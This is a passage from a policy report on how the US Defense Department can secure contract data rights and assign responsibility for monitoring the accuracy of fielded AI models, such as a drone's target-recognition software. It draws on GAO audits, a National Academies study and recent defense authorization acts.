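- **Sharing.** DoD may use the records for any government purpose and give them to testers, the CDAO and contractors bound by nondisclosure terms.
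- **Testing.** DoD and its test contractors may run each version on as many computers as the evaluation requires, and may report the results within the government.
- **Updates.** The vendor announces each new version in advance and keeps the last approved one available.
- **Use by the vendor.** The vendor may use DoD's footage and corrections only for DoD's work unless DoD agrees otherwise.
- **Retraining.** The contract sets a price for retraining, and DoD may keep using any version it paid to retrain.

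The recording term matters most, because DoD may be able to buy access to an existing log later but can't buy scores that the software never saved. Operational testers need the testing term to compare an update with the previous version on their reserved footage. The sharing term would let an office outside the program check the monthly counts, so the program manager wouldn't be the only person to see a bad result.

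DoD's rules permit such a bargain because they let the parties negotiate rights beyond the customary license, provided the agreement lists the software and each additional right. The program office should also make the export part of its acceptance test. Before the office pays, testers would fly the drone, download the records and open them without the vendor's help. If the contract promised only "reasonable access to logs," nobody would discover a missing key until somebody needed it.

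A program office that did not order the data it needs in the original contract has one possible remedy, a deferred ordering clause. Noncommercial contracts can include this clause, which lets DoD order data or software generated under the contract until three years after it accepts the last item or the contract is terminated, whichever is later. The clause defines "generated" as first created in performing the contract. A test report that the vendor wrote during development would clearly qualify, but a log that DoD's crew created two years after delivery might not. A drone may also stay in service long after the three years are over.

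It is also cheaper to ask for the data before signing. The White House made fixed-price contracts the default in April 2026, according to Wiley's *Deconstructing the DFARS Overhaul*. A fixed price covers only what the contract specifies, so a vendor can charge extra for exporting logs if the original terms left it out. A buyer has much more leverage before the software is installed. For example, Army officials told GAO that proposals for AI targeting software for the XM-30, a planned infantry combat vehicle, included license fees of around $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year in total. The Army, which had not yet installed the software, refused and began looking for a cheaper arrangement.

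### What GAO found in AI contracts

GAO reviewed documents and interviewed officials involved in 13 AI purchases at four agencies, covering 44 contracts and agreements awarded between September 2018 and February 2025. Four of the purchases were DoD's: an Air Force chatbot, the XM-30 targeting software, an Army project to build AI infrastructure and testing services, and Maven. GAO chose the cases for variety, so they can't show how common a problem is across DoD. But officials at all four agencies, and at the Department of Commerce, said that protecting government data and settling intellectual property rights was a challenge. Some with more established programs said the government should prioritize owning data over acquiring algorithms.

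Maven's history is the most useful for monitoring. Officials at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs the part that GAO examined, said DoD first funded it without well-defined requirements to get new capabilities quickly. They then found they couldn't hold vendors accountable for weekly deliverables because the contracts didn't specify clearly enough what was due. The program held a two-day meeting of lawyers, contracting staff and program officials on data rights. It wrote more specific data ownership terms into later contracts and was adding performance measures before awarding the next ones. Officials still wanted more training on rights clauses for AI.

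If one of DoD's oldest and best-known AI programs needed several rounds of contracts to learn this, a small office buying its first model will probably struggle. However, the account comes from the program's own officials, and GAO doesn't report whether the new terms got them more data or helped them detect a decline.

A hurried purchase can also prevent monitoring. FEMA used an existing contract to buy an AI tool for planning against natural disasters because a new contract would have taken too long. The existing terms limited what FEMA could add, and officials said they couldn't require the vendor to test the tool after the award. A DoD office that orders a model from a ready-made contract to meet a deadline could have the same problem.

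DoD also buys AI through "other transaction agreements", which are generally exempt from the standard purchasing rules. It used them in July 2025 for awards of up to $200 million each to four frontier AI companies. These agreements can attract companies that dislike the usual terms on intellectual property. They don't always include the protections of a standard contract, so officials have to decide which ones to add. What DoD may do with the logs therefore depends on the terms of each agreement.

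DoD has been slow to give its buyers standard contract language for AI. GAO reported in June 2023 that DoD needed department-wide guidance to inform AI acquisitions. DoD's 2022 Responsible AI plan called for standard clauses, including clauses on data rights, but the toolkit meant to supply them was reportedly still under development in September 2025. In 2026 GAO found that DoD's policies didn't require officials to record lessons from AI purchases. It recommended that officials do so and submit useful contract clauses to a shared government repository, and DoD agreed. Once DoD follows through, the next program office may be able to copy Maven's terms instead of working them out again.

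### What vendors want to protect

Vendors have good reasons to resist broad data clauses. A company may have spent years and its own money on a model that a competitor with the weights could copy in an afternoon. Outputs also carry some risk, because a rival with enough images and their confidence scores can train an imitation. If selling to DoD meant giving up such secrets, some of the best companies might sell only to civilian customers, and military crews would get worse software.

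The rules reflect much of this argument. They discourage demands for commercial vendors' technical information in order to encourage companies to offer commercial products. DoD recorded that some commenters on an earlier revision wanted to go further and asked it not to apply the noncommercial data clause to parts of a commercial product that the government had helped pay for. The current rules still apply that clause to technical data about those parts.

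The government replies that weak data rights have harmed it. In earlier work on weapons, GAO found that DoD reported reduced mission readiness and higher upkeep costs when it lacked the data rights it needed. AI adds a further problem, because a vendor with sole access to the logs decides what its customer learns about the product's failures.

DoD's and the vendor's interests conflict less over monitoring than over repair. To measure recall, DoD needs its own footage, the boxes the model drew and a reliable record of which version drew them. It doesn't need the source code or the vendor's training data, and a vendor would struggle to justify calling the boxes a trade secret when every crew member can see them. Confidence scores are a harder case, but nondisclosure terms and a ban on using the scores to train competing models would reduce the risk. DoD would need the weights to have another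 company retrain the model, and the vendor has a much stronger objection to sharing those. If a program office asks for everything in one clause, a dispute over the weights may prevent it from getting the monitoring data.

### New legislation and White House guidance

The distinction between privately and publicly funded development is based in statute, so DoD can't abolish it by rewriting the DFARS. Two provisions of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 indirectly affect DoD's bargaining position, though neither gives it a right to operational data. *Deconstructing the DFARS Overhaul* explains that Section 811 repealed a law on the determinations and notice to Congress involved in buying a major weapon system as a commercial product. That could lead DoD to buy more weapons on commercial terms, with fewer automatic rights. Section 1826 exempts nontraditional defense contractors,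 a group that includes many newer technology companies, from submitting certified cost data unless an official waives the exemption. This may make it harder for a contracting officer to judge whether such a company's price for exporting logs is fair.

The White House Office of Management and Budget went further for the government as a whole in M-25-22, its April 2025 memorandum on buying AI. The memorandum requires agencies to include contract terms on intellectual property and the use of government data, and states that agencies should be able to monitor an AI system regularly. For independent evaluations, agencies should use data that the vendor can't access and that resembles what the system processes in use. For the drone, that would mean new winter footage that the vendor had never seen.

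M-25-22 probably doesn't bind purchases of military systems. GAO treated DoD as an agency that should follow it, but didn't address whether it covers weapons. The White House deals with AI in national security systems through separate policies, including the memorandum of June 2026. This suggests that M-25-22 covers DoD's ordinary office software but not the armed drone. The drone's program office could still borrow terms from M-25-22, and vendors that sell to civilian agencies should already be familiar with them.

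## What auditors found and what has been proposed

Good contract terms can get DoD the data for monitoring, but someone still has to use it. A National Academies committee looked at this problem in the Air Force in 2023, and in 2025 GAO asked ten DoD components whether anyone would use the data. Congress and outside experts have both proposed ways to assign the work.

### GAO's survey of ten AI uses

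The survey was part of GAO's October 2026 audit of Responsible AI, which also covered the CDAO's vacancies and its lapsed working council. GAO did the audit because a Senate report on the fiscal year 2025 defense authorization bill called for one.

Between June 12 and August 14, 2025, each of the ten components answered questions about one of its AI uses. Bot Mutiny lists them as the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency. The uses included AI agents and automatic target recognition, which is the drone's task.

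EconoTimes reports these results:

| Subject | Result |
|---|---|
| Continuous monitoring of outputs after deployment | Seven said it would happen; three didn't know |
| Operational risks | Six said their offices had identified some; four said they had not |
| Requirements that match DoD's six Responsible AI tenets | Four said their case had none |
| Oversight bodies | Nine had set them up in guidance or begun to |
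| Oversight activities | Seven had taken steps to set them up |

Nobody said that monitoring wouldn't happen. But the three "don't know" answers are surprising, because Manual 5000.101 had been in force for six months and requires program managers to write a monitoring plan, which should have let respondents answer. Some of these answers may have innocent explanations. For example, the manual doesn't cover generative AI, and a system early in its development might not have a plan yet.

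Four offices had not identified operational risks, and only three respondents were unsure about monitoring, so at least one of the seven that expected monitoring had not identified the risks to watch for. By the same arithmetic, at least one of the seven had no requirements matching the tenets. If the drone's program office never listed missed trucks as a risk, it might monitor whether the software was running and how quickly it drew boxes, but never measure recall.

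The seven respondents described monitoring they intended to do after deployment, which isn't evidence that they did it. To confirm that it had happened, an auditor would need the dates of the checks, the number of confirmed targets in each, the results, and the name of whoever received them. "Monitoring outputs" can also mean very little, since the outputs don't include trucks the system missed.

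GAO cautioned that the ten cases can't show how common its findings are across DoD. CDAO officials thought DoD probably had more AI uses than the 378 that components had reported. Even if GAO had drawn the ten uses at random, three "don't know" answers would be consistent with a true share of about 7% to 65%. The survey is also somewhat old. It closed on the day DoD moved the CDAO under USD(R&E) and five months before the "AI-first" strategy, although GAO updated its case summaries through March 2026.

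### What got in the components' way

Bot Mutiny reports that the Air Force told GAO its industry partners' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. An office can still measure the recall of a model it can't inspect if it has footage and the model's outputs. Knowing which conditions to check is harder. If the Air Force knew that the drone's training images contained no snow, it could sample footage from the first snowfall. Without that information, it would have to check many conditions or wait for complaints, and it would struggle to tell whether retraining was likely to help.

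The Marine Corps didn't have Responsible AI tools in the classified environment. Staff working on a secret target-recognition model can't describe it in a tool on an unclassified network, so they would have to do without the tool or build their own. This should be easier to fix than opaque models, because DoD controls its classified networks and could install the tools there. However, software usually needs security approval first, and somebody has to maintain a second copy.

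GAO's two recommendations, on the working council's charter and the CDAO's staffing, remain open, and GAO has set no completion date. Neither would require a program to monitor anything. GAO also recommended that Congress consider directing DoD to carry out GAO's earlier AI recommendations.

### What the National Academies found in 2023

GAO asked about particular systems, while the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) followed an imaginary one through the Air Force's process. The report generously assumed that the AI fitted its aircraft, that someone had collected and labeled the data, that the requirements were reasonable, and that testers had the equipment they needed, including a way to get the model retrained.

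The process still failed when testers handed the AI over to an Air Force operating unit, which would in effect have had to maintain it. The committee concluded that these units had "no capacity, requirements, or infrastructure to monitor, retrain, or re-certify models". They also had nobody trained for the work.

The committee's argument was about procedures and drew on briefings from the Air Force's own test leaders. The committee did not inspect fielded models, of which the Air Force then had few. It also judged the Air Force no further behind than most other government organizations.

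Limited and divided authority was another weakness. In 2022 the Air Force gave the commander of its 96th Operations Group, a test unit in Florida, the additional role of chief of AI test and operations. The National Academies committee welcomed the appointment but found that nobody below the service secretary and the military chiefs could make the changes that AI testing needed across the department. As an example of divided authority, a speaker told the committee that the owner of a hardware program had put overly restrictive conditions on updates to an AI capability that the hardware carried. Such conditions could prevent a team from installing a better model that it had ready.

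The committee also saw a need for rules on urgent requests to change a fielded model, and pointed to existing procedures the Air Force might learn from. A unit that wants an aircraft modified submits a standard form. Units with electronic-warfare equipment, which detects or jams enemy signals, can request emergency reprogramming. A procedure like the one for emergency reprogramming looks like a good fit for the drone. A crew reporting trouble in snow would know what footage to send, who would retrain the model, and how much testing the new version needed before it returned to use.

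### What has changed since 2023

When the committee wrote, DOT&E had not published formal guidance on testing AI. One of its officials told the committee that DoD was "not where we need to be" and that almost no military studies existed to draw on. Manual 5000.101, the CDAO's testing frameworks and the 2025 guidebook have since provided much of the missing guidance.

Test specialists have also moved toward checking AI throughout development and after deployment. Shanahan, DoD's first AI chief, argues in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* that testing can't be "one and done" and has to continue through fielding and sustainment. The Air Force's Test Pilot School has started a course with Stanford University on testing AI and emerging technologies.

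Much less has changed for operating units. The manual's requirements are for program managers and testers, so a squadron can still receive an AI model without having anyone trained to check it. DOT&E now has far fewer people to apply the additional guidance.

### Four ways to assign the work

The main proposals would assign monitoring to a named person in each program, a central DoD office, or independent testers with regular access to data, or would have DoD report on it to Congress. The proposals could be combined, and none alone covers all four meanings of ownership.

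| Remedy | Sets the standard | Does the monitoring | Pays | Acts on the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named owner in each program | For that program, within DoD policy | Yes | Only with a budget of their own | Can start a repair; can't ground a unit's drones |
| Central DoD monitor | Yes | Pools results and audits some | Could pay for shared tools | Not without new authority |
| Independent testers with standing access to data | Advises | Checks a sample | No | Can report a problem and recommend a new test |
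| Reporting to Congress | Can require one by law | No | Yes, through appropriations | Slowly, by changing the law or the budget |

### A named owner

The National Academies committee wanted a "champion" for AI testing, a general or senior civilian with money and authority who would divide responsibilities among the test centers, the service's AI office and operating units. As a precedent, it cited the Air Force's response to a 2015 study that had recommended putting one person in charge of experimentation. The chief of staff gave the job to General Ellen Pawlikowski, who set up a planning group that was still active when the committee reported eight years later.

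DoD could apply the same reasoning to each fielded model and make one person responsible for ensuring the checks happen. The precedent is encouraging but only partly relevant. Pawlikowski already led a major command and could assign people to the work, while the person responsible for one drone's model would probably be a mid-level engineer or logistician.

DoD also already has many accountable officials, including program managers and portfolio acquisition executives. Adding another might only give them someone to blame. In 2022, the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations lacked the authority that the committee thought the job required.

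Program managers and portfolio executives are accountable for almost everything about a system, and monitoring is easy to postpone when a delivery is late. A separate owner would have less reason to postpone it. That owner would need a small protected budget for labeling and the right to send results directly to units without the program manager's approval. If every drone crew knew that the model's recall in snow was 60%, their commanders could use their existing authority to restrict it.

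### A central monitor

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* that oversight "can't be ad hoc" as AI becomes more embedded in defense. The CDAO is the most likely central monitor. It can already obtain data from DoD components. According to GAO, one CDAO branch is using "sandboxes", a type of interagency exercise, to compare AI uses with existing policy and find gaps, risks and problems with safety or performance. Another branch plans to collect lessons from Responsible AI tools and share them across DoD.

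In 2024 DoD OIG, the department's inspector general, had already recommended that the CDAO publish a plan for creating strategic performance measures with the department's components. Those measures could include how many fielded models had a recent accuracy check, though they might cover only the progress of AI programs.

Central review would involve a lot of work. If the central office only reviewed results that programs sent in, and each review took half a day, covering 378 AI uses every month would take 189 working days, or about nine full-time staff. The CDAO's three Responsible AI staff could review each use once a quarter if they did nothing else. A central reviewer would also lack local knowledge.

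A central office could monitor programs without reading everything. It could require every program to submit its counts in a standard format, have software flag missing or unusual results, and study a few systems closely each month. It could also pool small samples from units that use the same model. The CDAO would then be well placed to check the work of other monitors, though it would still be a poor replacement for them.

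The CDAO would also need authority to act on what it found. The Secretary could give it a limited power, such as suspending a model's approval when a program has missed two scheduled checks. Components would probably object that an official in Washington could disable a tool in the middle of an operation. Letting the unit's commander override a suspension by giving a written reason would address most of that objection.

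### Testers with standing access to data

Independent testers now depend largely on program offices to tell them when something has gone wrong. Standing access would let them retrieve recordings from fielded systems whenever they chose. The National Academies committee recommended installing instruments on fielded AI systems to record how performance changes, and asked the Air Force to consider placing experts in testing AI in operating units.

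The Center for a New American Security warned that technical measures might miss operational problems, which an embedded tester could notice. But a tester who lives with a unit may become reluctant to criticize it or the tools it likes. To reduce that risk, testers could remain under their own agency, which would write their performance reviews and rotate them regularly.

Cost is a more serious objection, because searching old footage would take testers away from new systems.

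They could do much of the job with a small sample, however. Suppose the program office searches 50 hours of winter footage that contains 100 trucks. The model marked 80 of them. The office's analysts spot only nine of the 20 it missed, so they record 80 out of 89 and report a recall of 90%. Testers then search a randomly chosen fifth of the footage. If the 11 trucks that the analysts overlooked are scattered through the recordings, the chance that at least one is in the testers' share is:

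P(at least one) = 1 − 0.8^11 ≈ 0.91

So ten hours of careful searching would expose a faulty count about nine times in ten. The testers would then know that the program's figure was wrong and that a full recount was worthwhile, though they wouldn't yet know the true recall.

Standing access also creates a security risk, because a collection of recordings showing where DoD's models fail would be very useful to an enemy. Testers could lower the risk by working on the network where a component already stores its footage and taking only the counts off it. They would still lack the money to retrain a model and the authority to stop anyone from using it.

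### Reporting to Congress

Congress can act on funding, which the other proposals mostly leave to DoD. It could require a short annual entry for every important AI system in use, giving the date of the last check, the number of confirmed cases, whether the result was below the threshold, and what DoD did about it. Sensitive entries could go in a classified annex.

An annual report would be too slow to protect a drone crew. A drop in recall in December 2026 would be covered in the report on fiscal year 2027, which might not reach Congress until early 2028. DoD might also miss the deadline, as DOT&E did with its report to appropriators on the effects of its reorganization. Once officials know that Congress will compare figures, some will choose thresholds that their systems can easily meet.

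These are good reasons not to use Congress as an alarm, but it can be useful without grounding drones. If an entry had no date for the last check, committee staff would learn that nobody had checked the model and could ask why or add money for analysts. Listing the number of confirmed cases would also make it harder to present a check of 12 vehicles as proof that a model was working well.

*Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes a year of public disagreements and frustration between Congress and the Pentagon, which may make honest reporting harder. Program offices that expect a hostile hearing have an incentive to reveal as little as possible. Congress could partly offset this by treating a low score with a repair plan more leniently than a missing score.

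### The 2026 law on assessing AI models

Congress has already adopted part of the central approach by requiring the CDAO-led team on assessing AI models. The requirement is in Section 1533 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, enacted on December 18, 2025. The text archived by AGORA sets these deadlines:

| Deadline | What DoD must do |
|---|---|
| June 1, 2026 | Establish the team |
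| January 1, 2027 | Name "functional leads", organizations with expertise in particular applications of AI |
| June 1, 2027 | Finish the assessment framework and governance structure |
| January 1, 2028 | Finish assessing all major AI systems |
| June 30, 2030 | Choose an office to take over the team's duties |
| December 31, 2030 | Close the team |

DoD must brief the congressional defense committees within 30 days of completing each of the first four steps. After the team closes, the Secretary must report on its successor's work at least once a year for three years.

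The team's required members include the military departments' AI chiefs and acquisition executives, along with representatives of the combatant commands, the Joint Staff and USD(R&E). DOT&E is not a required member, even though Directive 3000.09 makes it responsible for standards for how programs monitor autonomous weapons. The Secretary can add other offices, but if DOT&E is left out, DoD could have one standard for autonomous weapons and another for large AI systems, written by people with no duty to consult each other.

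Section 1533 mainly covers the first meaning of ownership, setting the standard. It provides no money for the assessments and no authority to withdraw a model that performs badly. The team could supply some of that authority itself, because it must develop a process for approving AI uses, and the framework must set time periods for validating models. The law allows, but doesn't require, DoD to make an approval expire unless the program shows that the model was recently validated. A planning staff's chatbot, for example, might then need a new accuracy test every six months to stay in use.

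Section 6602 of the same act comes closer to an order to monitor. According to Lawfare, it requires each intelligence agency to track the "efficacy" and "safety" of its AI systems, among other qualities, whether it bought or built them. This covers the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which are also part of DoD and were among GAO's ten components. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs part of Maven, therefore has a statutory duty to track how well its AI works, while an Army unit using a similar model may have no such duty.

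Section 1061 gives Congress more oversight of autonomous weapons, including of DoD's legal analysis. LawAI, a legal research group, also lists a policy on autonomous-weapon waivers among the act's notable provisions. Knowing about waivers would help Congress identify weapons that had skipped the outside check on monitoring, but Congress still would not know whether the component was monitoring them.

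### The bills for fiscal year 2027

*Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October 2026, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the next defense authorization act. Related proposals include the Senate text on reviewing autonomous weapons and the House draft's program for reporting AI incidents.

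The House Armed Services Committee draft also has a section on monitoring weapon platforms in near real time. It would expand a demonstration that Congress authorized the year before, but it deals with modernization and protection against cyberattack. Equipment that records unusual activity on a drone's computers might be adapted to save the model's outputs too, though someone would still have to search the footage for trucks the model missed.

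In June, Representative Pat Harrigan filed an amendment that would put the CDAO in charge of coordinating DoD's efforts to develop AI and move it into operational use (Harrigan 2026). It would change the 2019 defense authorization act, the law to which the inspector general traced the CDAO's inherited duty on "continuous evaluation". If Congress reopens that law, it could specify which systems the duty covers and who must carry it out.

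An authorization act sets policy, but most of the money comes from a separate appropriations bill. *Defense, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of the Senate's version, puts the total at nearly $1.1 trillion for DoD and the intelligence agencies. Searching 50 hours of footage a month would cost a tiny fraction of that, but a program office can't pay an analyst to do it unless the money is in its own budget.
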